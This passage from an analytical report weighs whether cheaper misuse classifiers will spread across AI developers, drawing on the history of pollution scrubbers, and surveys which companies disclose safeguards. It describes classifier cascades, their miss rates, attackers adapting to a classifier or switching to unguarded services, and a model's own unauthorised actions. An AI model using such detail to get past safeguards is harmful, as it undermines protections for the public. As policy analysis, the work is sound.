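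A misuse classifier resembles a scrubber in that the model itself works as before, which would put it in the category where innovation reliably lowers marginal cost. A cascade may be an exception at the strictest settings. To catch the well-disguised attacks that its probe misses, a developer has to send far more traffic to the expensive second classifier, which loses much of the saving for a few extra catches. The cascade still costs less in total, but the last few units of protection may cost more than under the old design.

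Cheaper computing also does nothing about the extra false refusals that come with a stricter threshold.

### Amodei's prisoner's dilemma

Amodei worried that AI companies with classifiers against biological weapons would start to remove them to lower their costs. He pointed out that some of Anthropic's competitors used these classifiers and others didn't, and that nothing required a company to keep them. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, which no single company could prevent by behaving well on its own. He thought that industry standards and outside evaluators might help, but that governments might eventually have to step in, beginning with transparency rules.

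A made-up case shows how the dilemma depends on cost. Two rivals each spend $1 billion a year on serving their models. A company that drops its classifier loses an average of $30 million a year to scandals, and so does its rival, because customers and governments lose trust in the whole industry. The table gives one company's yearly loss in millions of dollars, leaving out fixed costs and false refusals.

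| What the company does | Loss if its rival keeps a classifier | Loss if its rival drops its classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a classifier with 5% overhead | 50 | 80 |
| Keeps a classifier with 1% overhead | 10 | 40 |
| Drops its classifier | 30 | 60 |

At a 5% overhead, a company is $20 million better off without its classifier, whatever its rival does. So both drop theirs, and each loses $60 million instead of the $50 million it would have lost if both had kept them. At a 1% overhead, each company is better off keeping its classifier whatever its rival does, so both keep theirs.

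This result depends on the $30 million figure. If a company expected its own scandals to cost it only $5 million a year, it would drop even the 1% classifier. The table also leaves out victims' losses, which could be far larger.

Anthropic's accounts suggest how strong the temptation is in practice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, gives revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter of 2026. Adjusted margins leave out some expenses, and by the ordinary measure Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, according to a November securities filing. Assuming that serving customers took 40% of revenue, a 23.7% overhead on all of that spending would use up 9.5% of revenue, or most of the adjusted margin. A 5% overhead would use up 2% of revenue, and a 1% overhead only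 0.4%.

A rival that dropped first-generation classifiers could therefore have cut its prices by nearly a tenth. Dropping a 1% classifier allows a cut of less than half a percent, which few customers would notice. As far as computing costs go, Amodei's worry was reasonable at 5% but is weak at 1%.

Other pressures could still lead a company to remove a classifier, and false refusals are probably the most important. If they cost each company in the example $25 million a year in lost business, keeping the 1% classifier would cost $35 million and dropping it would cost $30 million, so the dilemma would return. AI customers seem to react quickly when they dislike a product. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong competing model from OpenAI. This suggests that a company with close competitors could lose more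 from annoying its customers than from running a probe, though it doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

Companies are more likely to keep an existing safeguard than to build a new one. If a company already has a classifier, it has already paid to build it, and removing it saves only the upkeep. Building a new one can delay a launch, since a company that has a new model ready but no tested classifier for it must either wait or launch with weaker protection.

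A company that wants fewer complaints can keep its classifier but raise the threshold for blocking or cover fewer topics. It can still truthfully say that it has a classifier, and outsiders would find the change hard to detect. At a 1% overhead, a company seems more likely to weaken the classifier this way than to remove it, because weakening it wins back annoyed customers without the bad publicity.

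### Reputation, customers and courts

The inequality does not include Amodei's own reason for keeping the classifiers. He writes that Anthropic uses them, despite their cost, because it feels this is right. The company began using them in mid-2025, before the cheapest designs were available, when its tests suggested that its models were getting close to being dangerous. A company whose leaders think this way may keep a safeguard that loses money.

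It is hard to say how long such a motive would last under pressure from outside investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company will admit outside evaluators whether or not other developers do, but it will take the other steps in its proposals on the pace of AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. A company that took the prisoner's dilemma seriously would probably behave this way. However, the founders keep control through a special class of shares, so new shareholders could not easily force them to cut spending on classifiers.

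Reputation gives even a selfish company some reason to keep its safeguards. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation as a business risk and warns that its technology could pose catastrophic risks to humanity. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the list is poor evidence of how likely or expensive they are. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects a serious failure to bring Anthropic legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and less trust from business customers. He was talking mainly about AI agents that go wrong by themselves, but a misuse scandal could do similar damage. He also notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand, so it probably has more to lose than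 a competitor that made few promises about safety.

Business customers supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue by PitchBook's estimate, and existing customers spend about 40% more each year. At that rate, a customer who pays $1 million this year would pay about $4.4 million over three years. If even a few such customers left after a scandal, the lost revenue would have paid for a good deal of computing for safeguards.

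These customers may not want the safeguards in question. A bank wants to be sure nobody can trick its customer-service assistant into insulting people or revealing account details. It has much less at stake if a stranger uses the same model to work on a pathogen, unless the resulting scandal makes the model embarrassing to use. Some customers, such as security firms and biology laboratories, do work that classifiers often block. Customer demand therefore gives developers more reason to deploy safeguards that protect the customer than ones that protect the public.

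Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, because a customer could use their product to build a dangerous virus. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. No US federal rule required them to screen orders. Fear for their reputations evidently hadn't led them to screen effectively, though the study doesn't show whether they skipped screening to save money or screened badly.

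Liability can make up for weak customer demand, because it gives victims a claim on the company. American courts often judge negligence by a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, including harm to other people. If a classifier would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year, a company that declined to use it would be negligent if it cost $12 million a year, but not if it cost $239 million. So where courts apply this test, a fall in the cost of a safeguard can make a company liable for not having it.

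It is uncertain how far courts will apply the test to AI misuse. A victim would have to prove that the model's help made a difference to the attack and that a classifier would probably have stopped it. The developer could also argue that the attacker is to blame for committing the crime. Finally, a company worth $5 million could not pay a $1 billion judgment, so liability is the weakest incentive for the small developers for whom the fixed cost is already the main obstacle.

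## How cost and regulation spread pollution controls

Coal-fired power plants faced a similar decision long before AI developers did. A scrubber removes sulfur dioxide from a plant's exhaust, but it gives the plant nothing extra to sell, and many of the people it protects live far away. American utilities could have bought scrubbers decades before they did, but most waited until a law gave them a reason. Scrubbers became cheaper only after that. Cost still had some influence on which plants installed them, and better technology seems to have led some governments to regulate earlier.

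### How to read an abatement-cost curve

An abatement-cost curve is a chart of how much pollution a plant, an industry or a country could prevent, and at what cost. The consulting firm McKinsey popularised the usual kind in 2007. To build one, an analyst lists the available measures, estimates how many tons of pollution each would prevent and at what cost per ton, and orders them from cheapest to most expensive. Each measure is drawn as a block whose width shows the tons it prevents and whose height shows its cost per ton. If a firm has to pay €50 for each ton it emits, it minimises its costs by adopting every measure that costs less than €50 per ton, and no others.

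Glenk, Meier and Reichelstein (2025), in *Constructing Carbon Abatement Cost Curves*, worked out a more careful version for European cement plants, which need permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Cement is hard to clean up because only about a third of its emissions come from burning fuel, while the rest come from limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide when heated. The researchers calculated which of nine measures that are nearly ready for use a typical plant, emitting 832,000 tons a year, would choose at different carbon prices.

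| Carbon price per ton | Cut in the plant's emissions | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 5% | Grinds its cement more finely, so that it needs less of the heated limestone |
| €85 | 34% | Also burns more biomass and uses recycled concrete and calcined clay |
| €126 | 78% | Installs a kiln that captures the carbon dioxide from limestone |
| €141 | 96% | Moves to a system that captures carbon dioxide from both limestone and fuel |
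| €1,249 | 99.7% | Adds a second capture system |

The average carbon price in 2023 was €85, which would be enough to make cutting emissions by about a third worthwhile. Cuts grow much faster as the price rises above €100, where carbon capture starts to become worthwhile.

The plant would respond just as unevenly if the technology became cheaper and the carbon price stayed the same. At a carbon price of €85, going from a 34% cut to a 96% cut would cost the firm about €40 a ton more than it saved on permits. The plant still wouldn't install carbon capture if it became €10 a ton cheaper, but the firm would roughly break even if the extra cuts became €40 a ton cheaper. With no carbon price, the plant would stop at the 5% cut that saves it money and adopt further measures only if they cost nothing.

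These figures describe what a cost-minimising firm would do, and real firms have only roughly matched them. Glenk and colleagues report that three large producers have begun to adopt the cheaper measures. But one of the three, Heidelberg Materials, also fitted the first industrial-scale capture unit at a cement plant. The unit used amine scrubbing, which is never the cheapest choice in the calculations, perhaps because the cheaper options weren't yet available to buy.

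Abatement-cost curves have some well-known faults, and the first row of the table shows one of them. If finer grinding saves money even without a carbon price, it is odd that some plants have not already done it. Many curves begin with several supposedly profitable measures, often ways to save energy, that firms have not adopted. Some managers may have overlooked them, but the analyst may also have left out real costs, such as the managers' time or the output lost while the plant is shut for the work. If so, the cost estimates for the other measures on the curve are probably too low as well. Published overheads for misuse classifiers may also leave out real costs.

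The usual curve is also drawn as if measures didn't affect one another. If a plant emits 100 tons and two measures would each halve its emissions, together they prevent only 75 tons. The second measure therefore prevents 25 tons and costs twice as much per ton as the curve shows. Cement has many such overlaps. For example, a capture system has less to catch if the plant already uses less limestone. Glenk and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of combinations of measures instead of single ones. Nine measures give 512 possible combinations. Only 18 were worth considering, and only nine were the best choice at some carbon price. AI safeguards overlap in the same way. If refusal training has already made a model hard to misuse, a classifier stops fewer attacks and so costs more per attack stopped.

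Finally, the curve shows the cost of each measure at one point in time, although costs often fall once firms start using a technology. Scrubbers are the best-documented example.

### Laws created the market for scrubbers

Sulfur dioxide irritates the lungs and causes acid rain, and power plants have been its main source in the United States. The most common kind of scrubber passes their exhaust through a wet mixture containing limestone, which reacts with the sulfur dioxide and removes it. Modern scrubbers remove at least 95% of the sulfur dioxide.

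Power stations in London were using scrubbers as early as 1926. The US government began paying for research on them in the 1950s, but in 1971 only three commercial units were running on American power plants. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces how their use then spread. The federal air pollution laws of 1955 and 1963 supported research but required almost nothing of power plants. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 led to national limits, and from 1971 a new coal plant could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (a measure of the heat in its fuel). The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

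A plant could meet the 1971 limit by burning low-sulfur coal, and many utilities preferred that. They also sued, arguing that scrubbers were unproven. Congress tightened the law in 1977, and the resulting 1979 rules required new plants to remove 70% to 90% of their sulfur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. Even then, manufacturers sold fewer scrubbers than they had expected. The rules covered only new and heavily modified plants, so utilities had a reason to keep their old ones running.

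The 1990 amendments finally covered the old plants, through a system of tradable permits. Again the market for scrubbers was smaller than expected, because utilities mostly switched to low-sulfur coal and put scrubbers on only a few plants.

Taylor and colleagues think regulation did more than public research money to get scrubbers invented. Until the late 1960s, inventors filed no more than four relevant US patents a year, and after 1970 they never filed fewer than 76. In a simple regression, laws and expected laws explained 39% of the variation in patents, while public research spending explained 4%. This comparison slightly favors the laws, because the researchers had to choose how long inventors responded to each one, which makes a good fit easier to find. But the jump after 1970 is hard to explain without regulation. Patents also peaked in 1988, when Congress was considering a tougher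 law that it didn't pass, which suggests companies were responding to the prospect of a rule.

The early scrubbers were expensive to run. Deposits blocked them, and crews sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or even dynamite. As utilities learned the chemistry, they hired or trained specialists to run the equipment. Using records from 88 American plants, Taylor and colleagues estimate that each time the total amount of electricity generated with scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating them fell to 83% of its previous level. After n doublings, the cost is therefore:

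C = C₀ × 0.83ⁿ

The cost falls to 57% of its starting level after three doublings, and halving it takes nearly four. This rate is typical for a manufacturing industry. The savings therefore depended on plants running scrubbers while they were still expensive, which few would have done without the rules.

The price of a new scrubber for a standard plant and level of removal also halved over about twenty years. Most of that drop came before 1990, under the older rules.

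Anthropic's classifiers followed a similar sequence, although no law required them. The company deployed them while they were still expensive, and the large computing bill gave it a reason to develop a cheaper version. A developer that never deployed the first version had much less reason to do that.

### How much the technology improved

Other researchers have found much less progress than Taylor and colleagues. *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology* (Bellas, 1998) used data on the design, performance and cost of scrubbers at American coal plants and found no significant improvement. The cost of running each scrubber did tend to fall as it got older, which fits the evidence that operators learned from experience. The disagreement is mostly about whether a newly built scrubber was better than one built ten years earlier.

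The data may be part of the explanation. The falling purchase prices that Taylor and colleagues report come from cost projections for a standard plant, and actual plants may have paid something different. But Popp (2001) points out in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that Bellas used the passage of time as a measure of technical progress. That measure is crude if progress came in bursts. Popp's own patent data suggest that inventions before 1990 did lower operating costs.

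Lange and Bellas (2005), in *Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation*, found that scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run than older ones. This seems to have been a one-time drop rather than a continuing decline in costs. By then scrubbers had to compete with low-sulfur coal and with permits, so manufacturers may have cut their prices.

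Popp also cites Carlson and colleagues (2000), who attributed about 20% of the change in marginal abatement costs between 1985 and 1995, or $50 a ton, to technical change. The estimate covers plants that cut emissions by burning low-sulfur coal, and most of the rest of the saving came from a fall in the price of that coal. Pollution-control technology therefore contributed little to the largest cost reduction in this period.

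By these estimates, scrubbers improved slowly or hardly at all, whereas Anthropic's published overhead for its classifiers fell more than twentyfold in about a year. The history of scrubbers is therefore weak evidence of how firms react when a safeguard's overhead suddenly falls to almost nothing.

### Which power plants installed scrubbers

The 1990 law is useful for comparing the effects of cost and regulation because plants differed in both. *Technology Diffusion and Environmental Regulation* (Frey, 2008) followed 777 generating units at existing coal plants from 1990 to 2002. A plant usually has several units, and each can have its own scrubber. All 777 units came under the new permit system, in two phases, and some also faced strict state limits. Only 42 received a scrubber.

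Frey used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Here the "death" is the installation of a scrubber. The model estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a unit without a scrubber will get one at a given time:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The first term, h₀(t), is a baseline that all units share. Each x is a characteristic of the unit, such as its age, and each coefficient b is the estimated effect of that characteristic. A coefficient of zero leaves the hazard unchanged, because exp(0) is 1, and a coefficient of 0.69 doubles it.

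To include cost, Frey estimated what a scrubber would have cost at each unit that never bought one, based on the costs of 192 actual scrubbers and adjusted for factors such as the unit's size and the coal it burned. The main results are below, with multipliers and ranges calculated from Frey's coefficients and standard errors.

| Characteristic of the unit | Coefficient | Multiplies the hazard by | 95% range |
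|---|---|---|---|
| Strict state limit (1.2 pounds or less) | 2.582 | 13.2 | 6 to 29 |
| Among the cheapest quarter of units to equip | 0.930 | 2.5 | 0.9 to 7 |
| In the first phase of the permit system | 0.912 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5 |

A strict state limit had by far the largest effect. The effect is visible even without the model, since only about 7% of all units had strict limits, but those units received 13 of the 42 scrubbers. Frey estimates that more than ten times as many units would have installed scrubbers if every state had set a strict limit.

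The evidence on cost is weaker. Units in the cheapest quarter were about two and a half times as likely to install a scrubber, but the range of uncertainty just includes no effect. Frey also included cost as a continuous measure. In the main model, doubling the expected cost lowered the hazard by only about 15%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In a version that allows for unmeasured differences between companies, the reduction was about 56%. The main model may understate the importance of cost because it includes two measures of cost, and part of the effect of each may be attributed to the other. Forty-two installations are also few for estimating seven effects.

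Still, regulation does not necessarily matter five times as much as cost, because a strict limit is a large change and being in the cheapest quarter may be a small one. Frey compares units that were cheaper or more expensive to equip, whereas the claim about AI concerns a technology that gets cheaper for everyone. Frey's cost figures also cover only installation, because the data on operating costs were unreliable. For AI safeguards, the running cost is better known than the installation cost.

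Because of the permit system, every unit in the sample also had a price on its emissions or soon would. Cost helped determine which units bought scrubbers, but the study can't show how cheaper scrubbers would have affected adoption where polluting was free. More than nine in ten units complied in other ways, such as burning different coal or buying permits, so a scrubber had to be cheaper than those alternatives, not just affordable. An AI developer under mild pressure also has cheap alternatives, such as filtering a few keywords or tightening its terms of use.

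The journal version of the study, Frey (2013), reaches the same conclusions about cost, state limits and the first phase, and adds that larger units were more likely to install scrubbers because their expected costs were lower. Results for nitrogen oxides are similar. According to Frey's summary, *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion* (Popp, 2006) found that strict regulation was the best predictor of which control technology an American coal plant chose, and that better technology had a small but significant effect.

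### When better technology brings rules forward

So far, regulation has come first and costs have fallen later. Lower costs can also lead to regulation, because a government is more willing to require something that is cheap and known to work. If that happens with AI safeguards, a fall in cost could increase adoption even among developers that would never have adopted them voluntarily.

Lovely and Popp (2011), in *Trade, technology, and the environment*, looked for this effect in the dates when countries first limited emissions from coal plants. The 2008 working paper version describes the data and results in detail. Six countries in the sample limited sulfur dioxide before 1980, and all but the Philippines had incomes of roughly $15,000 to $20,000 per person (in 1995 dollars) at the time. Later adopters tended to be poorer. One explanation is that the early adopters had paid to develop the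 technology, which later ones could buy ready-made.

To test this, Lovely and Popp followed 39 countries from 1980 to 2000, using the same kind of survival model as Frey but with the passing of a law as the event. They measured the state of the technology by counting patents, giving older ones less weight, and combined this with a measure of how open each country was to trade. Nearly all scrubbers came from companies in four rich countries, so a country with high trade barriers would find it harder to get them.

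They found that openness to trade had two opposite effects. As the technology improved, open countries became more likely to regulate. But openness also made regulation less likely, because firms that compete with imports can't easily pass the cost of a scrubber on to customers and so have more reason to lobby against the law. The first effect became larger than the second once the stock of patents reached about twice its 1980 level, between 1990 and 1993. Most of the poorer countries in the sample passed their laws after that.

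The result for sulfur dioxide is fairly convincing, but the results for nitrogen oxides are weaker. For mild limits, which plants can meet with cheap boiler changes, the effect of access to technology was about a third as large and disappeared when trade barriers were measured differently. For strict limits, which require expensive equipment, access to technology had no significant effect. Strict limits appeared mainly in rich countries and in Eastern European countries, where the wish to join the European Union mattered more than the state of the technology.

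The stock of patents in a given year is the same for every country, so the study can't separate its direct effect from anything else that changed over time, such as growing knowledge about acid rain. To address this, the study compares open and closed economies, but open economies may pick up foreign ideas about regulation along with foreign equipment. Patents are also only a rough guide to price.

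Some laws automatically require stricter pollution controls when those controls become cheaper. From 1977, applicants for permits to build large new sources of pollution in the United States had to show that they would use the "best available control technology". As Popp explains, an applicant could reject a stricter technology by showing that it would be unreasonably expensive. When the technology became cheaper, applicants could no longer reject it on those grounds, so the requirement tightened without a new law. From 1987, applicants had to start with the strictest technology available and justify each step down from it. The negligence test that American courts use could have a similar effect on AI developers.

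The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, is a faster but less clear-cut example. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further American regulation seemed unlikely and the substitutes would have cost more than CFCs. In 1986, while governments were discussing an international treaty, the company said that substitutes could be on the market in about five years if regulation created demand for them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed rich countries to halving their use of CFCs. In 1990, when the first substitutes were nearly ready for large-scale production, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

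The substitutes still cost more than CFCs, so their existence, rather than their price, probably helped the later agreements. How much it helped is hard to say, because evidence of damage to the ozone layer was growing over the same years. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and soon linked it to CFCs.

For AI, the fall in cost that makes regulation easier may already have happened. In early 2025, requiring misuse classifiers would have added almost a quarter to companies' computing costs, and companies could have objected that this would ruin them. They could not plausibly make that objection to an increase of 1%. But Lovely and Popp's other finding also applies, because AI developers sell worldwide and compete with foreign rivals, which makes it harder to pass the remaining costs on to customers.

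### Rules that closed plants

The Montreal Protocol also affected companies that made chlorine, an ingredient of CFCs. Of the three ways to make chlorine, one used mercury, which is poisonous and builds up in living things, and another used asbestos. The third, the membrane cell, was the newest and cleanest. Membrane cells accounted for less than 1% of American chlorine capacity in 1975 and 20% in 2001.

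Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion*, tested whether regulation had caused this change. They used separate survival models for conversions to membrane cells and for plant closures. Of 51 existing plants with complete data, only eight converted, and none of the regulations on chlorine production had a significant effect on conversion. Plants were less likely to convert when the price of chlorine was high, probably because converting means stopping production, which costs more when the product is valuable. Abatement-cost curves tend to omit this kind of cost.

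Of 55 plants, 21 closed. A typical plant had about a 2% chance of closing in a given year. That chance rose by about 15 percentage points for plants affected by the Montreal Protocol, and by about 11 for plants affected by a 1998 rule on paper mills, which used chlorine as bleach. Both rules reduced demand for chlorine. Older and dirtier plants were more likely to close, so the industry became cleaner on average although few plants had changed their methods.

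Both results are uncertain. The study included only eight conversions, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The estimated effects on closures are large, but they are statistically significant only if the underlying chance of closing is assumed to stay constant from year to year. When Snyder and colleagues allowed that chance to change, it rose over time, and the estimated effects of both rules shrank and were no longer significant.

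The study is still useful because it points out that a safer technology can also spread as old equipment goes out of use. AI models go out of use much faster than factories. A developer that adds a classifier only to its new models may cover most of its traffic within a year or two, as customers move to them, whereas a utility that put scrubbers only on new plants would have had to wait decades. Downloaded copies of open-weight models are an exception, since they can stay in use indefinitely.

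A strict AI rule could also lead a small company to shut down if a classifier would cost more than the whole business is worth. This would remove an unguarded service, but also all of its harmless uses.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The comparison between scrubbers and misuse classifiers works best for the firm's side of the decision, because both mainly protect people outside the firm. The evidence from power plants therefore gives fair reason to doubt that lower costs alone will persuade a developer to adopt classifiers if it has nothing to lose from misuse.

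Pollution control is a much worse guide to what happens after a firm adopts a safeguard. A power plant's sulfur dioxide can be measured, so the American system could require plants in its first phase, from 1995, to hold a permit for each ton they emitted. An AI developer can count the requests its classifier blocked, but some of those were harmless, and it can't count the harmful requests that got through because the classifier didn't detect them. The best it can do is rely on test attacks.

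This makes it difficult to draw an abatement-cost curve for misuse. The width of each block would have to represent the amount of harm prevented, and nobody has a unit for that. Tons of sulfur dioxide from different plants are roughly comparable, but a thousand blocked requests for basic chemistry may prevent less harm than one blocked request from somebody able to build a weapon. The government also can't charge for harm it can't measure, except after an attack that investigators trace.

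The other difference is that people who misuse AI adapt, so a classifier that stops 95% of attacks today may stop far fewer once attackers have studied it. A scrubber that removes 95% of sulfur dioxide today will remove about the same share next year if the crew maintains it, because sulfur dioxide always reacts with limestone in the same way. Scrubber operators kept all the benefit of what they learned, but AI developers lose some of it because attackers learn too. Developers may therefore have to put some of the money they save on computation into finding new attacks and retraining the classifier.

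Attackers can also switch to a service without safeguards. If ten identical power plants supply a region and nine install scrubbers that remove 95% of their sulfur dioxide, total emissions fall by 85.5%, and the tenth plant pollutes no more than before. But if nine of ten equally capable AI services install classifiers, a determined attacker can use the tenth, and the number of successful attacks may hardly change. The outcome is better if the tenth model is much weaker, because it gives the attacker less help. Counting the companies that have adopted a safeguard would therefore be a reasonable way to measure progress for scrubbers, but it can be misleading for AI, where it matters more whether any highly capable model is available without the safeguard.

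## Which large AI developers deploy safeguards, and whether cost explains it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run misuse classifiers on their own services, and all three started before the cheapest designs came out in January 2026. xAI says it has filters for weapons requests but hasn't described them. Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, have released a little evidence about their safeguards, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have released almost none. The dates suggest that more dangerous models, rather than cheaper classifiers, prompted the first deployments. Cost seems to have affected which models the companies covered first, and which of their other safety promises they kept, more than whether they deployed classifiers at all.

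### What each company has disclosed

Anthropic switched on its classifiers in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic, they covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were meant to block extended help with building such weapons, not single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Slower, more powerful classifiers search for jailbreaks afterwards, and Anthropic exempts some users from the blocking. By mid-2026 its classifiers also covered cyberattacks. No other developer has published as much about what its classifiers cost and how often attackers get past them.

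OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. Its system card describes a cascade that checks all traffic, with a fast classifier for biology followed by a reasoning model. Training alone had produced safe answers to 88% of prompts from biologists trying to break the model, which left the other 12% to the runtime safeguards.

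OpenAI also published error rates, which few companies do. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content. On deliberately difficult cases, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous replies, and about a third of the replies it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI accepted those false alarms so that it would miss fewer dangerous replies. OpenAI added cyber safeguards in February 2026 and extended them to a general-purpose model for the first time in March, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

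In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced safeguards against weapons-related misuse for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety practices, compared companies' safeguards in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. It found that Google used classifiers but disclosed almost nothing about them, not even whether they blocked harmful answers. Kramár and colleagues have since described in detail Google's probes for detecting cyber misuse.

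xAI announced filters against biological and chemical weapons in the same month, for a model it had released in July. It didn't explain what the filters were or how well they worked. AI Lab Watch points out that the model answered direct requests about making sarin, but allows that xAI may have kept the filters narrow on purpose.

The best source on the other five companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Meta's safety framework of April 2026 lists classifiers, rate limits and abuse monitoring as possible defences against cyberattacks, and mentions systems that would block dangerous answers about chemistry and biology. The framework describes what Meta may do, so it is weaker evidence than a system card for a product in use.

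Z.ai told the institute that it has a safety team of at least ten technical staff, whose work includes safety classifiers, but it did not say which harms the classifiers cover. It also said it had tested its ability to tighten safeguards worldwide at short notice. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework and did not answer the institute's survey.

| Company | Weapons or cyber safeguard announced | Harms named | What the company has disclosed | Index score (out of 4.3) |
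|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Weapons, later cyberattacks and others | Design, cost and results of attacks | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Biology, later cyberattacks | Design and error rates | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Weapons, later cyberattacks | Little on weapons, much on cyber probes | 2.01 |
| Meta | April 2026 (framework only) | Cyberattacks, chemistry, biology | Possible measures | 1.32 |
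| Z.ai | No date | None | A survey answer | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | None found | None | How it divides safety work between teams | 0.87 |
| xAI | August 2025 | Biology, chemistry | That filters exist | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | None found | None | Almost nothing | 0.47 |
| Mistral | None found | None | Almost nothing | 0.33 |

### Why a failing grade doesn't mean there is no classifier

The index in the last column of the table measures much more than runtime safeguards, so it does not rank companies on those alone. Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The indicators include whistleblower protection, military contracts, watermarks and whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

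No indicator is specifically about misuse classifiers. The closest, Risk Treatment, covers safeguards on deployed models along with access controls and monitoring. It is one of four indicators in its area, and each area counts for a sixth of the overall score. Reviewers could choose their own weights within an area, but with equal weights Risk Treatment would be 1/24 of the total. At that weight, going from an F to an A on it would raise Mistral's overall score from 0.33 to 0.50, which is still an F.

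The grades can differ considerably from the record on classifiers. xAI scores below Alibaba, although xAI has announced a weapons filter and Alibaba hasn't. One reason is xAI's F for current harms. Reviewers criticised the company because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others, including minors, which a weapons filter doesn't prevent.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. DeepSeek or Mistral could be running a good classifier that outsiders don't know about, and a company that publishes a good design may not use it on everything. AI Lab Watch thought some companies' safeguards looked adequate when switched on, but couldn't tell whether they were always on.

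### The first classifiers came before the savings

Anthropic's decisions in early 2025 suggest that its use of safeguards depended more on how capable its models were than on cost. In February, the company announced classifiers that added 23.7% to serving costs. It released its next model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, without them because it judged that the model didn't need that level of protection. Three months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers. Anthropic had not reported a large reduction in their cost by then, but its models had become more capable.

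Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require the classifiers under its own policy, but it couldn't rule this out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had prepared the classifiers in anticipation of such a model. Amodei later wrote that tests from mid-2025 suggested language models might double or triple someone's chance of success in several relevant areas.

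OpenAI gave a similar account. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its earlier models had been close to its threshold, and this one was slightly more capable. So it took precautions, which included a reasoning model that was probably expensive to run. When Google and xAI announced their safeguards in August, they too said that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities.

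All four companies therefore acted within about three months of one another, and at least four months before Anthropic and Google published their cheap designs. Anthropic and Google had researchers working on cheaper classifiers, so they may have accepted high costs because they expected them to fall, but they were still willing to pay them for a while.

Cost may have affected which models got safeguards first. Anthropic put classifiers on Opus 4 but not on Sonnet 4, a cheaper model released at the same time. Google started with safeguards on Deep Think, which it sold only to subscribers on its most expensive plan, rather than on the more widely used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A classifier costs less in total on a premium product because the product has less traffic.

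The companies' explanation was that the other models lacked dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch argues that their published test results didn't show this. If that is right, companies have some discretion in deciding when a model has crossed a threshold, and could delay that decision for their most-used models until they can afford to safeguard them. But any such delay was short. OpenAI had similar safeguards on GPT-5, its main chatbot model, by August 2025, and Anthropic safeguarded Sonnet 4.5 later that year, both before the January papers.

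### What changed after the cost fell

The clearest effect of the cheaper technology has been to strengthen existing safeguards. OpenAI added activation classifiers to its cyber safeguards in July 2026, six months after Anthropic and Google published their results. Those safeguards already included a system for detecting cyberattacks.

OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity, but its summary of the safeguards mentions activation classifiers only for the two larger models, Sol and Terra, and not for Luna, the cheapest. The company says it adapted the safeguards to what each model can do. Cost could also have played a part, since safeguards add proportionally more to the cost of running a cheap model. The three models share a developer, staff and legal risks, so those factors don't complicate the comparison, but it still doesn't separate the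 effect of cost from that of capability.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in September the company delayed parts of the development and release of its next model for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. It did so because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. The company also warned that the new checks would interrupt some legitimate work. For a developer competing closely with rivals, weeks of delay could easily cost more than running a 1% classifier for a year.

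### Safety frameworks as a reason to act

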